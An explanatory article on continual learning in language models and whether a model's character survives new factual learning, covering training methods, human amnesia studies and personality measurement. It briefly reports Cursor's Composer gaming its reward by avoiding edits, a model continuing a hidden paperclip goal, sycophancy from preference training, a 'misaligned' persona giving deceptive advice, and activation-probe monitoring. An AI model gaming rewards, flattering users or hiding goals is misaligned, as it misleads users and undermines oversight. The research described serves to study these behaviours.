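# Personality and factual knowledge in language models: what continual learning keeps and what it loses

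## How a language model learns, and where later learning can be stored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. Training gives it information about the world, such as the capital of Peru or the contents of a manual. It also gives the model a character, meaning stable ways of behaving, which include its manner, habits such as asking before acting, and values that show across many situations. Both are stored in the same set of numbers. In ChatGPT, Claude and most other well-known systems, those numbers stop changing once the model is released, but researchers and companies are working on models that keep learning while in use. Whether such a model can learn new facts and keep its character depends on how it is trained and where the new learning is stored.

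### Prediction, weights and activations

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "The capital of Peru is", a well-trained model assigns nearly all the probability to "Lima".

Training compares these predictions with real text. For each token in a document, the model's error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

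loss = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then works out which direction to move each adjustable number in the network to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The adjustable numbers are the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes each weight as controlling how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random and end up holding what the model has learned. The model uses the same weights for every question, but its units also take on temporary values, called activations, which change with each new token of the text it is processing.

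*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example of a network with three units. A researcher runs texts about cats through it, averages the activations and gets something like [0.8, 0, 0.35]. An arrow from [0, 0, 0] to that point gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a text's activations lie along that direction, the more the text has to do with cats. Real models have thousands of units in each layer, but researchers look for directions that track flattery or calm in much the same way.

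A model can also use information that was never in its training data if that information is in its context window. This is the text the model can take in at one time: the conversation so far, any attached documents, and usually some instructions from the developer. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A fact that was only in the window is lost when the conversation ends, unless some software has saved it.

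### What each stage of training supplies

Developers train language models in stages, and *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the usual three. Pretraining, the long first run of next-word prediction, teaches language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training continues on narrower material, such as code, medical databases or a company's internal documents, and teaches the model facts about that domain. Post-training then draws out particular behaviour, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or holding a conversation.

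The standard procedure trains a model in stages, but it doesn't reserve some weights for facts and others for personality. Pretraining text includes many people behaving in particular ways, so a model has already been exposed to many characters before its developers begin to give it one. Later training on facts can also affect behaviour. In Thinking Machines' experiment, further training on company documents weakened a model's ability to follow instructions.

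Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In one common method, supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the wanted output, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can give the model little information about what went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model wrongly answers 21 to a mathematics problem. The update makes that attempt less likely, but the score does not show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

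Preference training teaches a model using judgements about which answers are better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards. Booth recalls in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that the method won praise in 2022 for turning unruly models into well-mannered chatbots. It can also make them pathologically agreeable, because it rewards answers that please the graders.

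Distillation trains a "student" model to match the outputs of a "teacher", often a larger model. The student may imitate text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token, which gives the student detailed correction of its own mistakes. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which students trained by imitation picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. So style and knowledge need not transfer equally well, although this alone does not show that a model stores them in different places.

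Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the size of an update by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on. If a layer uses a weight matrix W, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Thin matrices of width 32 contain about 262,000 in total, less than 2% as many. Transformer compares the add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook. A note is fine for adjusting a recipe, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

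### Learning after release

Developers normally do all of this before release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Transformer points out that this is good for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily push it towards racism, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it lose its original training.

Continual learning is learning that continues after a model's release, so that its later behaviour depends on its experience in use. The research field of that name is older than chatbots and has a more general aim, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as acquiring new knowledge while keeping the old. Researchers commonly train a model on a series of tasks and, after each one, test it on all the tasks so far. The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp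 drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, traces this result to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on networks in which training on a new task overwrote the weights that had solved the old one. Modern language models are far larger but still have the problem.

A model whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it can't learn anything new either. Researchers call this the tension between stability and plasticity. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats the two as separate requirements, because strong protection of old abilities can leave a model unable to pick up new ones. A low rate of forgetting is therefore not enough to count as success. The standard remedies for forgetting all have to balance the two, whether they mix old data in with the new, penalise harmful changes to the network,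 or give each task some weights of its own.

Continual learning research defines stability and plasticity by performance on tasks, so the definitions don't cover character. A model could keep its scores on every earlier test of mathematics and coding and still become curter, more flattering or less ready to admit a mistake. For character, stability has to mean that the model's dispositions survive the update. Plasticity is harder to define, because a user may want the model to learn some new habits along with the new facts.

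### Text, activations and weights

A lasting change to a model's behaviour can be made in the text that software supplies to it, in its activations as it runs, or in its weights.

Stored text is the simplest of these. A program keeps notes or documents and places them in the context window when they are relevant. In retrieval-augmented generation, the most common technique, the program first searches the store for passages relevant to the user's question. The weights do not change, and anyone with access to the store can read, correct or delete an entry. The drawbacks are that a passage has no effect if the search misses it, and that the context window can hold only a limited amount of text.

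The main chatbots rely heavily on this method. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. The 2024 version saved notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles notes from past chats, and the 2026 version also revises the notes as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is a set of topics that the user can open and edit, and it is on by default for individual accounts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that ordinary chats and the company's Cowork agent have shared one memory since August 2026. *Always-On Agents* finds that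 agents in general also adapt mostly through retrieval and stored records, with little retraining.

Much of what these stores contain is information about the user, but ChatGPT's memory can also include instructions on how to respond, and Claude's includes the user's preferences about communication. A text store can therefore change how a model behaves towards one person without changing the underlying model that everyone uses.

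Activations disappear once the model finishes processing a text, so a lasting change to them requires storing a direction and a rule for applying it on every run. Researchers call this steering. In the three-unit example, adding a multiple of [0.8, 0, 0.35] to the activations would push the output towards cats. Anthropic and its research fellows studied several models with publicly available weights and found a direction closely linked to the helpful, professional behaviour of an assistant. They could then limit activations along that direction to keep the model from drifting into another character.

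That work was done in the laboratory. In commercial systems, the uses that companies have described mostly involve reading activations without changing them. Booth reports that Anthropic already runs probes, small models trained to recognise a particular pattern of activations, to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing urgency at Anthropic about improving and deploying such monitoring, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

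A model can use what it has stored in its weights without searching for the right note or taking up room in the context window. The disadvantage is that new learning shares the weights with everything else the model has learned. Most companies change the weights only when they prepare a new version. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, so experience from use can eventually affect the weights of a later model. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA.

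Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

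Composer also learned an unintended habit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and at one point it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. If this had continued, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Choosing when to ask and when to act is a matter of working style as much as skill, and learning from use changed it as a by-product. But the cause was a flaw in the reward, so the case doesn't show whether learning new facts alone would have a similar effect.

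Text, activations and weights overlap as places to store learning. Supplied text works by changing the activations, and saved chats can become training data. An edit to the weights may also amount to steering the activations. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by writing a short program that altered some of its weight matrices, without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this edit was equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the activations at that moment. Many commentators had taken it for a new kind of weight editing.

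A line of algebra makes the equivalence plain. Suppose a layer turns its input h into Wh, and someone adds to W the product of a column of numbers d and a row of numbers s. The layer now produces

(W + ds)h = Wh + d(sh)

Since sh is a single number, the layer's output is the old output plus a multiple of the direction d. A LoRA add-on of width 1 has exactly this form. Where a change is stored therefore affects who can inspect it and how easily they can undo it, but does not determine what kind of change it is.

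Users of a workplace assistant would presumably like it to know this week's price list but otherwise behave as it did last week. Stored text can already supply the price list. Training could put it into the weights, along with much else that is too large or complicated for notes, and Composer shows that a company can retrain a working product several times a day. If a model learns new facts every week, does it remain the same character?

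## What personality means in a model, and how it differs from knowing facts

To check whether a model has kept its personality, we first need to define personality. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on measuring how language models behave, cites a classic psychological definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that observers infer from a pattern of behaviours.

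Because a model's output is partly random, a trait in a model is a matter of rates. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken. A model that stands by the answer in 90 of 100 such conversations has a stronger disposition to stand firm than one that does so in 40. A disposition can therefore be written as a conditional probability:

p(behaviour | situation)

A model's character consists of many such dispositions, which count as character only if they hold across different topics, users and wordings. A model that stands firm on arithmetic but gives in on politics has two narrow habits rather than a general trait of firmness.

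### Character and its near relations

Suppose a user who is plainly proud of their business plan asks a model to review it, and the costs add up to the wrong total. The model needs knowledge and skill to spot the error. Whether it mentions the error depends on its values, meaning what it puts first when considerations such as honesty and kindness conflict. Whether it uses one blunt sentence or a gentle paragraph is a matter of style. Values and style are both part of character, but either can change without the other.

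If the user also asks for the review to fit on one page, keeping to that limit is instruction following, which models with very different personalities can do equally well. If the user asks the model to play a stern investor, the investor is a persona, and a harsh review in that role is poor evidence of how the model usually behaves. The default assistant is also a persona, the one a model plays when nobody asks for another.

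If a user asked for help hiding a fraud, a model might refuse. Refusal can come from values, but a model could also learn to refuse whenever certain words appear, and a warm model and a cold one may refuse exactly the same requests. The model might also write that it always gives frank feedback, but it could have learned this statement about itself the same way it learned the capital of Peru, and the statement may be false.

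In the blog post *Personality as Programme*, izaktait defines personality more widely, as a combination of beliefs, desires, dispositions and norms, and argues that all four could be separated from an AI model's memory and moved to another model. But if every belief is part of personality, then learning any fact changes it, and whether personality survives learning becomes a trivial question. A definition that leaves out beliefs about the world is more useful. For example, a shop's AI assistant that learns of a product recall will change its behaviour and start warning customers about the product, but its disposition to warn people of danger stays the same.

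### Knowing how and knowing that

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory* (Klein, German and colleagues, 2004) describes "knowing that" as knowledge people can state in propositions, and "knowing how" as acting on the world in ways that are hard to put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they keep their balance.

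Klein and colleagues match Ryle's distinction to the one psychologists make between declarative memory, which holds facts, and procedural memory, which holds rules and skills. Declarative memory consists of semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as that apples are edible, while episodic memory holds events people remember living through, such as arriving late for an appointment.

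Character is closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing facts, since a teacher can be patient without being able to state any rule of patience. But character is a tendency rather than an ability. A model may be able to define rudeness and write a convincingly rude letter for a novelist, yet still be courteous to almost everyone who uses it. Asking a model to write an insult therefore tests what it can do rather than what it tends to do. This difference matters a great deal for language models because pretraining has exposed them to so many characters.

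### Evidence from amnesia and dementia

If people's character depended on their memory of events, losing that memory should damage their character. The best-known studies of amnesia tested only whether patients could still describe their own traits, which is a narrower question.

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a man researchers call K.C. could not recall any event from his life. The psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked him to rate how well a list of adjectives described him. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) reports 78% agreement between his two sets of ratings, and 73% agreement between his ratings and his mother's ratings of him.

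Klein and colleagues then studied W.J., an 18-year-old student who had lost her memory of events in a fall. Five days after the fall, she could not recall anything that had happened to her in the previous six months, roughly her time at college, although she knew which classes she had attended. She rated herself at college on 80 adjectives, then again four weeks later, after her memories had returned. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. For two students without memory loss, it was 0.78. W.J.'s ratings of her high-school self correlated less strongly (0.53) with her later ratings of her college self, so she was not just describing herself as she had been at school.

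K.C. and W.J. still had most of their general knowledge. D.B., a 79-year-old man who became amnesic after a cardiac arrest, had lost much of that as well. Klein (2014) reports in *Sameness and the self* that D.B. could not give the year of his birth and believed that the British had discovered America in 1812. His ratings of his own traits were still consistent with his daughter's ratings of him, but he could not rate her accurately.

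Klein takes this as evidence that people store knowledge of their own traits separately from other facts. In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) suggest that a patient may instead imagine a situation, notice how he or she would be inclined to act, and work out the trait from that. If so, D.B. did not need a stored description of himself, because he still had the dispositions. The same review describes K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose behaviour had changed. Her case shows that a self-description can be detailed but out of date, because her ratings of herself matched how her family remembered her before the illness and not how her daughter and caregiver saw her now.

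The evidence so far concerns what K.C. knew about his traits, but the traits themselves also changed. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of amnesic patients' relationships, reports that he was thrill-seeking and extroverted before his accident and reserved afterward, though still friendly and polite. The facts he had learned before the accident were relatively intact. Frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front of the brain, can have a similar effect. *The neurobiology of moral sense* describes patients who lose empathy and begin to break social rules while their memory remains relatively well preserved.

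Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, compared how different losses affect the way patients seem to their families. They surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. In one question, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was still the same person underneath. The average was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three groups of patients had similar difficulty with daily life.

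The respondents also rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits, some closely tied to morality and some hardly at all. In a statistical model that included the main symptoms together, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of the patient seeming a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language loss had a small effect (0.15), and amnesia, depression and change in the less moral traits had no measurable effect. This suggests that, to people who know someone well, a change in values affects whether that person seems the same more than a change in manner or a loss of memories does. The survey relied on volunteers from online support groups who were looking back over years of illness. *The moral self and moral duties* also acknowledges, about related experiments, that judging someone to be less similar is hard to separate from judging them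 to be no longer the same person.

The human cases show that brain damage can affect character and factual knowledge separately, but they are weak evidence about artificial networks. Brain regions have different functions, and injury or disease can damage some and spare others. K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. A standard language model has no counterpart to it, since facts and manners share the same weights. The damage also differs, because disease destroys tissue, whereas further training makes small changes to many weights at once. The amnesia studies are limited evidence even about brains, as they rest on a few patients, and Klein and colleagues caution that such patients' deficits are rarely complete.

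### When a habit depends on knowledge

Some traits cannot be defined without mentioning knowledge, and the clearest example is the habit of admitting ignorance. To say "I don't know" at the right moments, a model needs some way to tell which questions it can answer, and a disposition to admit when it can't, even if it could easily make up something plausible.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions, half of which included invented names or things, and had the models state their confidence when answering and again on review. If the stated confidence is much higher than the share of correct answers, the model is overconfident. But a researcher can't tell from this result alone whether the model failed to detect its ignorance or detected it and stated high confidence anyway.

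Learning new facts makes the habit of admitting ignorance even harder to track. A model might be unable to answer 40 of 100 questions and admit this for 30 of them. After further training, it might be unable to answer 20 and admit this for 15. Users would hear "I don't know" half as often and might conclude that the model had become overconfident, but it would still admit ignorance on 75% of the questions it could not answer. A fair comparison must include only questions that the model cannot answer at the time of each test. If the rate on those questions fell from 75% to 30%, the model's character would have changed, however many facts it had learned.

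### Why a model's description of itself can be wrong

The simplest way to measure a model's personality is to ask the model about itself. Researchers usually give it a questionnaire designed for people and ask it to rate statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. This method can't detect when a model behaves differently from how it describes itself. For example, a model that calls itself patient may still become curt with a user who asks the same question five times.

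*Your LLM, Your Style* notes that long-term studies have linked people's personality scores to divorce, success at work and mortality. Language models' scores are often steady but have little to do with how the models behave. Han and colleagues gave 12 models personality questionnaires, then tested them for risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a test were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on its sycophancy.

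The questionnaires may be partly to blame. Even in people, a Big Five score seldom correlates above about 0.2 with any specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour being tested, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while Big Five scores still predicted nothing. A correlation of 0.40 is in the range found for people's intentions.

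Much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers moved the test to a new conversation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. On a test of stereotyping, the more strongly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were, and this relation was stable.

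Kocielnik and colleagues could also explain why the sycophancy results differed so much. The models described themselves much the same way in both set-ups, but their conduct changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the context window. The questions had been influencing the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Users don't normally give a model a questionnaire before they chat with it, so the result from separate conversations is the better guide to ordinary use.

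Human questionnaires may also ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about habits on which language models are known to differ, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers fell into five reliable groups. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, but the models' answers still did not predict how many words they wrote.

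Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. A model answering a question about its patience draws on knowledge of facts, which Ryle called "knowing that", but being patient does not depend on such knowledge. If this is right, retraining could change a model's conduct without changing its self-description, as happened with K.R. In that case, developers could not rely on a model's description of itself as patient after an update to show that it still was.

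### Measuring what a model does

The alternative is to watch the model behave and have someone judge the result. The difficulty is to find situations that bring out one trait at a time. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, tried their scenarios on people first and kept the 11 in which people's decisions matched their questionnaire scores. They then gave both the scenarios and a questionnaire to 14 models and calculated the gap between them:

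gap = average over the five traits of (questionnaire score − behaviour score)²

The gap was 0.445 for people and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model, which correspond to typical differences of about 0.7 and 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The smallest Qwen3 model had a gap of only 0.189, but this was because it had no marked traits, with all its scores close to the middle of the scale. The method also assumes that a scenario reveals the same trait in a model as it does in people.

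Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often have another language model do the scoring. This can work well for a narrow question with detailed criteria. When Yang and colleagues checked 200 responses, their model's score was within one point of the human raters' in 98.5% of cases. Model scoring is riskier for broader qualities. Contreras found that model judges and people agreed moderately about which models were responsive, a quality that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. But the models' own claims to be responsive correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. With just 25 models, this difference is only suggestive, but a developer who used model judges alone could have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate.

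A third method gives the model a choice between traits and records which it picks. *Open Character Training* (2025), which trains models to have chosen characters, calls these choices revealed preferences and uses them because self-reports had proved unreliable. It converts the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, the model would pick a trait rated 200 points above another about 76% of the time. The scores give a broad profile and show which traits rose or fell relative to the others after training. Because they are relative, the ranking could stay the same even if the model became less inclined to show every trait.

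Researchers can also train a classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples to recognise a particular character's writing. It takes so little computing power that they can run it on thousands of replies from every new version of a model. But it may learn whatever cue is easiest, such as favourite phrases or sentence length. It could then pass a model that became dishonest but kept its catchphrases, or fail one that kept its values but wrote more plainly.

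Researchers need to know how much a trait varies before any new training. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, removing the questionnaire from the conversation hardly altered the pattern of stereotyping. The correlation between results with and without the questionnaire was 0.98 for stereotyping, but −0.02 for sycophancy. A change in sycophancy after an update could therefore come from the wording of the test, so researchers need to repeat the test in many contexts before and after the update to tell whether the trait itself has changed.

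Researchers who change a model's personality also need to score its ability separately. In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues changed the Big Five traits of two small models and tested the models' reasoning and performance as agents alongside the traits. Fine-tuning produced the strongest traits but made the models worse at their tasks. A single quality score would have mixed the two effects.

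## How a model acquires a character

Pretraining exposes a model to many characters, but after post-training the model plays the same one, the assistant, with nearly every user. Researchers explain this change in two ways. Post-training may select and refine a character the model could already play, or it may build dispositions the model did not have. If post-training mainly selects a character, later training could switch the model to another one and change many traits at once. If it mainly builds new dispositions, later training is more likely to add or erode dispositions one by one.

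### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the case for selection. To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. In one example, a model with no post-training continued a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David secretly wanted the job himself and gave her a lukewarm reference. A model that can predict what David would do can also predict what a helpful assistant would do. Developers have made rudimentary assistants from models with no post-training by placing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant in the context window.

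On this view, post-training changes the model's picture of who the assistant is. A strict version treats every training example as evidence about the assistant's character, which the model weighs by Bayes' rule:

p(character | example) ∝ p(character) × p(example | character)

Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions secret, and they train it to say it doesn't know them. Suppose also that the model starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is honest and a 10% probability that it lies when convenient. If an honest assistant would give this false answer 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, one training example with that answer would raise the probability of a dishonest assistant from 10% to about 85%. Either character would be about equally likely to answer "I can't share them", so training on that answer would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Marks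 and colleagues recommend it for this reason, although real training changes the probabilities in much smaller steps than in this example.

Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues is behaviour that developers had no reason to teach. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. Researchers have also found directions linked to the assistant's character in the activations of models that have had only pretraining.

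These cases show that pretraining supplies material for the assistant, but post-training may add some of its own. An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that it does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. Post-training mostly concerns what the assistant writes, but here it changed what the model wrote for the user. The assistant's preferences may influence all of the model's text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

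The two explanations also suggest different patterns of transfer. If training selects a character, a few examples of honesty in one setting should make the model more honest in many others. If training builds separate habits, the change should be strongest in situations like those in the training data. Narrow transfer would not rule out the first explanation, though, because an unfamiliar situation might lead the model to play a different character.

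### The thin-layer claim

An older and simpler claim is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that makes it helpful and safe, mainly teaches it which format and style to use when talking to users. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in a 2023 project called LIMA ("less is more for alignment"). They fine-tuned a model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning, and obtained a capable chatbot.

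Later work gives mixed support to the part of this claim about abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which fits the idea that later training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. But they also cite a 2025 study by Donoway in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Networks can in principle learn this way, since Go programs that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength without seeing any human games.

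LIMA's result is weaker evidence about character. A few examples can have large effects if they change which character a model plays, so a small amount of training does not imply a shallow change. Good answers to ordinary questions also reveal little about what a model would do under pressure or in unfamiliar work. Researchers can test this only by deliberately giving a model a character and then trying to dislodge it.

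### Training a character step by step

Companies have published few details of how they train a model's character. *Open Character Training* was the first project to release a complete method, with code, data and trained models. It started with three small models already trained as assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and gave each of them 11 personas in turn. Some personas mainly concerned manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Others involved values, including a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and a "misaligned" one that gives harmful advice while appearing helpful.

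The researchers first wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's constitution, for example, includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease people gently. They revised the wording after seeing how early models turned out.

Next came a form of preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. The prompts combined LIMA's with new ones that bore on the constitution. The method, direct preference optimization, treats the teacher's answer as the chosen one and the student's own answer as the rejected one. For each pair, the main part of the loss is

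loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(chosen) − change in log p(rejected)])

Both changes are measured from the model's starting point, and β was 0.1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10, the loss drops to about 0.13. The student therefore learns to answer in character without seeing the constitution, and to avoid its old way of answering. An added penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far two models' predictions differ, kept the student from moving too far from the original model.

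In the last stage, the model produced its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including a request for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 conversations with itself, playing the same persona on both sides. Supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts taught it details of the character that the constitution had left out. Both training stages used LoRA adapters, which the researchers merged at the end.

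### How firmly the character holds

The researchers' revealed-preference test had each model choose between random pairs of traits from a list of about 150. The models did not name their choices, so GLM 4.5 Air judged from the answers which trait each had chosen. Before training, Qwen leaned towards being methodical and formal, while Gemma was enthusiastic and even anxious. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

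The models also became less inclined to show opposite traits, such as arrogance, which the constitutions had not told them to avoid. Selection would predict this, since gentle people are seldom arrogant. But the student models had also learned to reject their old answers in favour of those from a single teacher, which could explain part of both results. The teacher model was also the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as judges can introduce bias and circularity.

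They then tried to make the models drop their personas by adding instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer. Models that were given a persona only through written instructions often went back to answering like a standard assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the best average results.

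A second test began each conversation with an answer from the original model, in its usual style, then asked the trained model to respond to "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong identifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained without the last stage, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. Training on the model's descriptions of itself and its self-conversations evidently made the behaviour more persistent, even though such descriptions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves.

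Much of what these models learned was style. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama said only that it couldn't help. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions also declined, each in its own voice. But the same method can also change what a model tells people. Llama trained on the misaligned persona scored 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, down from 67.4%. The persona's constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, so the model may still have known many of the answers it got wrong. Misaligned Qwen's score hardly changed, from 74.1% to 73.5%.

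The researchers conclude that the other personas they tested, loving and flourishing, had little or no effect on general ability. Most of the changes on their five benchmarks were small, and some were improvements. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by about 10 points with both personas. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. The margins of error were just over 1 point. So at least one model scored lower on truthfulness with a persona described as telling hard truths.

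### From conversation to work with tools

All of this training was conversational. A later experiment tested whether the released models also show their characters when they work as agents, using software tools to carry out a task. It covered ten of the 11 personas because access to the misaligned one was restricted. In ordinary chat, the results closely matched the original ones, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma.

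In the agent test, each model received a long set of instructions, a list of tools and a task. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email, and the classifier then tried to recognise the persona from the body of the email. The scores were now between 0.29 and 0.55, depending on the model. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so a good deal of the character had survived, though much less in some personas than in others. Models without the last stage of training scored only 0.18 to 0.26.

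The email format could itself have caused some of the drop, so in a follow-up, the models drafted the same kind of email without the tools and the rest of the agent set-up. Most of the drop came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email format. The scores probably overstate the loss, because the classifier was trained on chat answers and may be worse at judging emails. A sarcastic assistant may also be showing good sense when it writes a polite business email for someone. The experiment measured the models' manner, not their values, and a loss of values in agent work would matter more.

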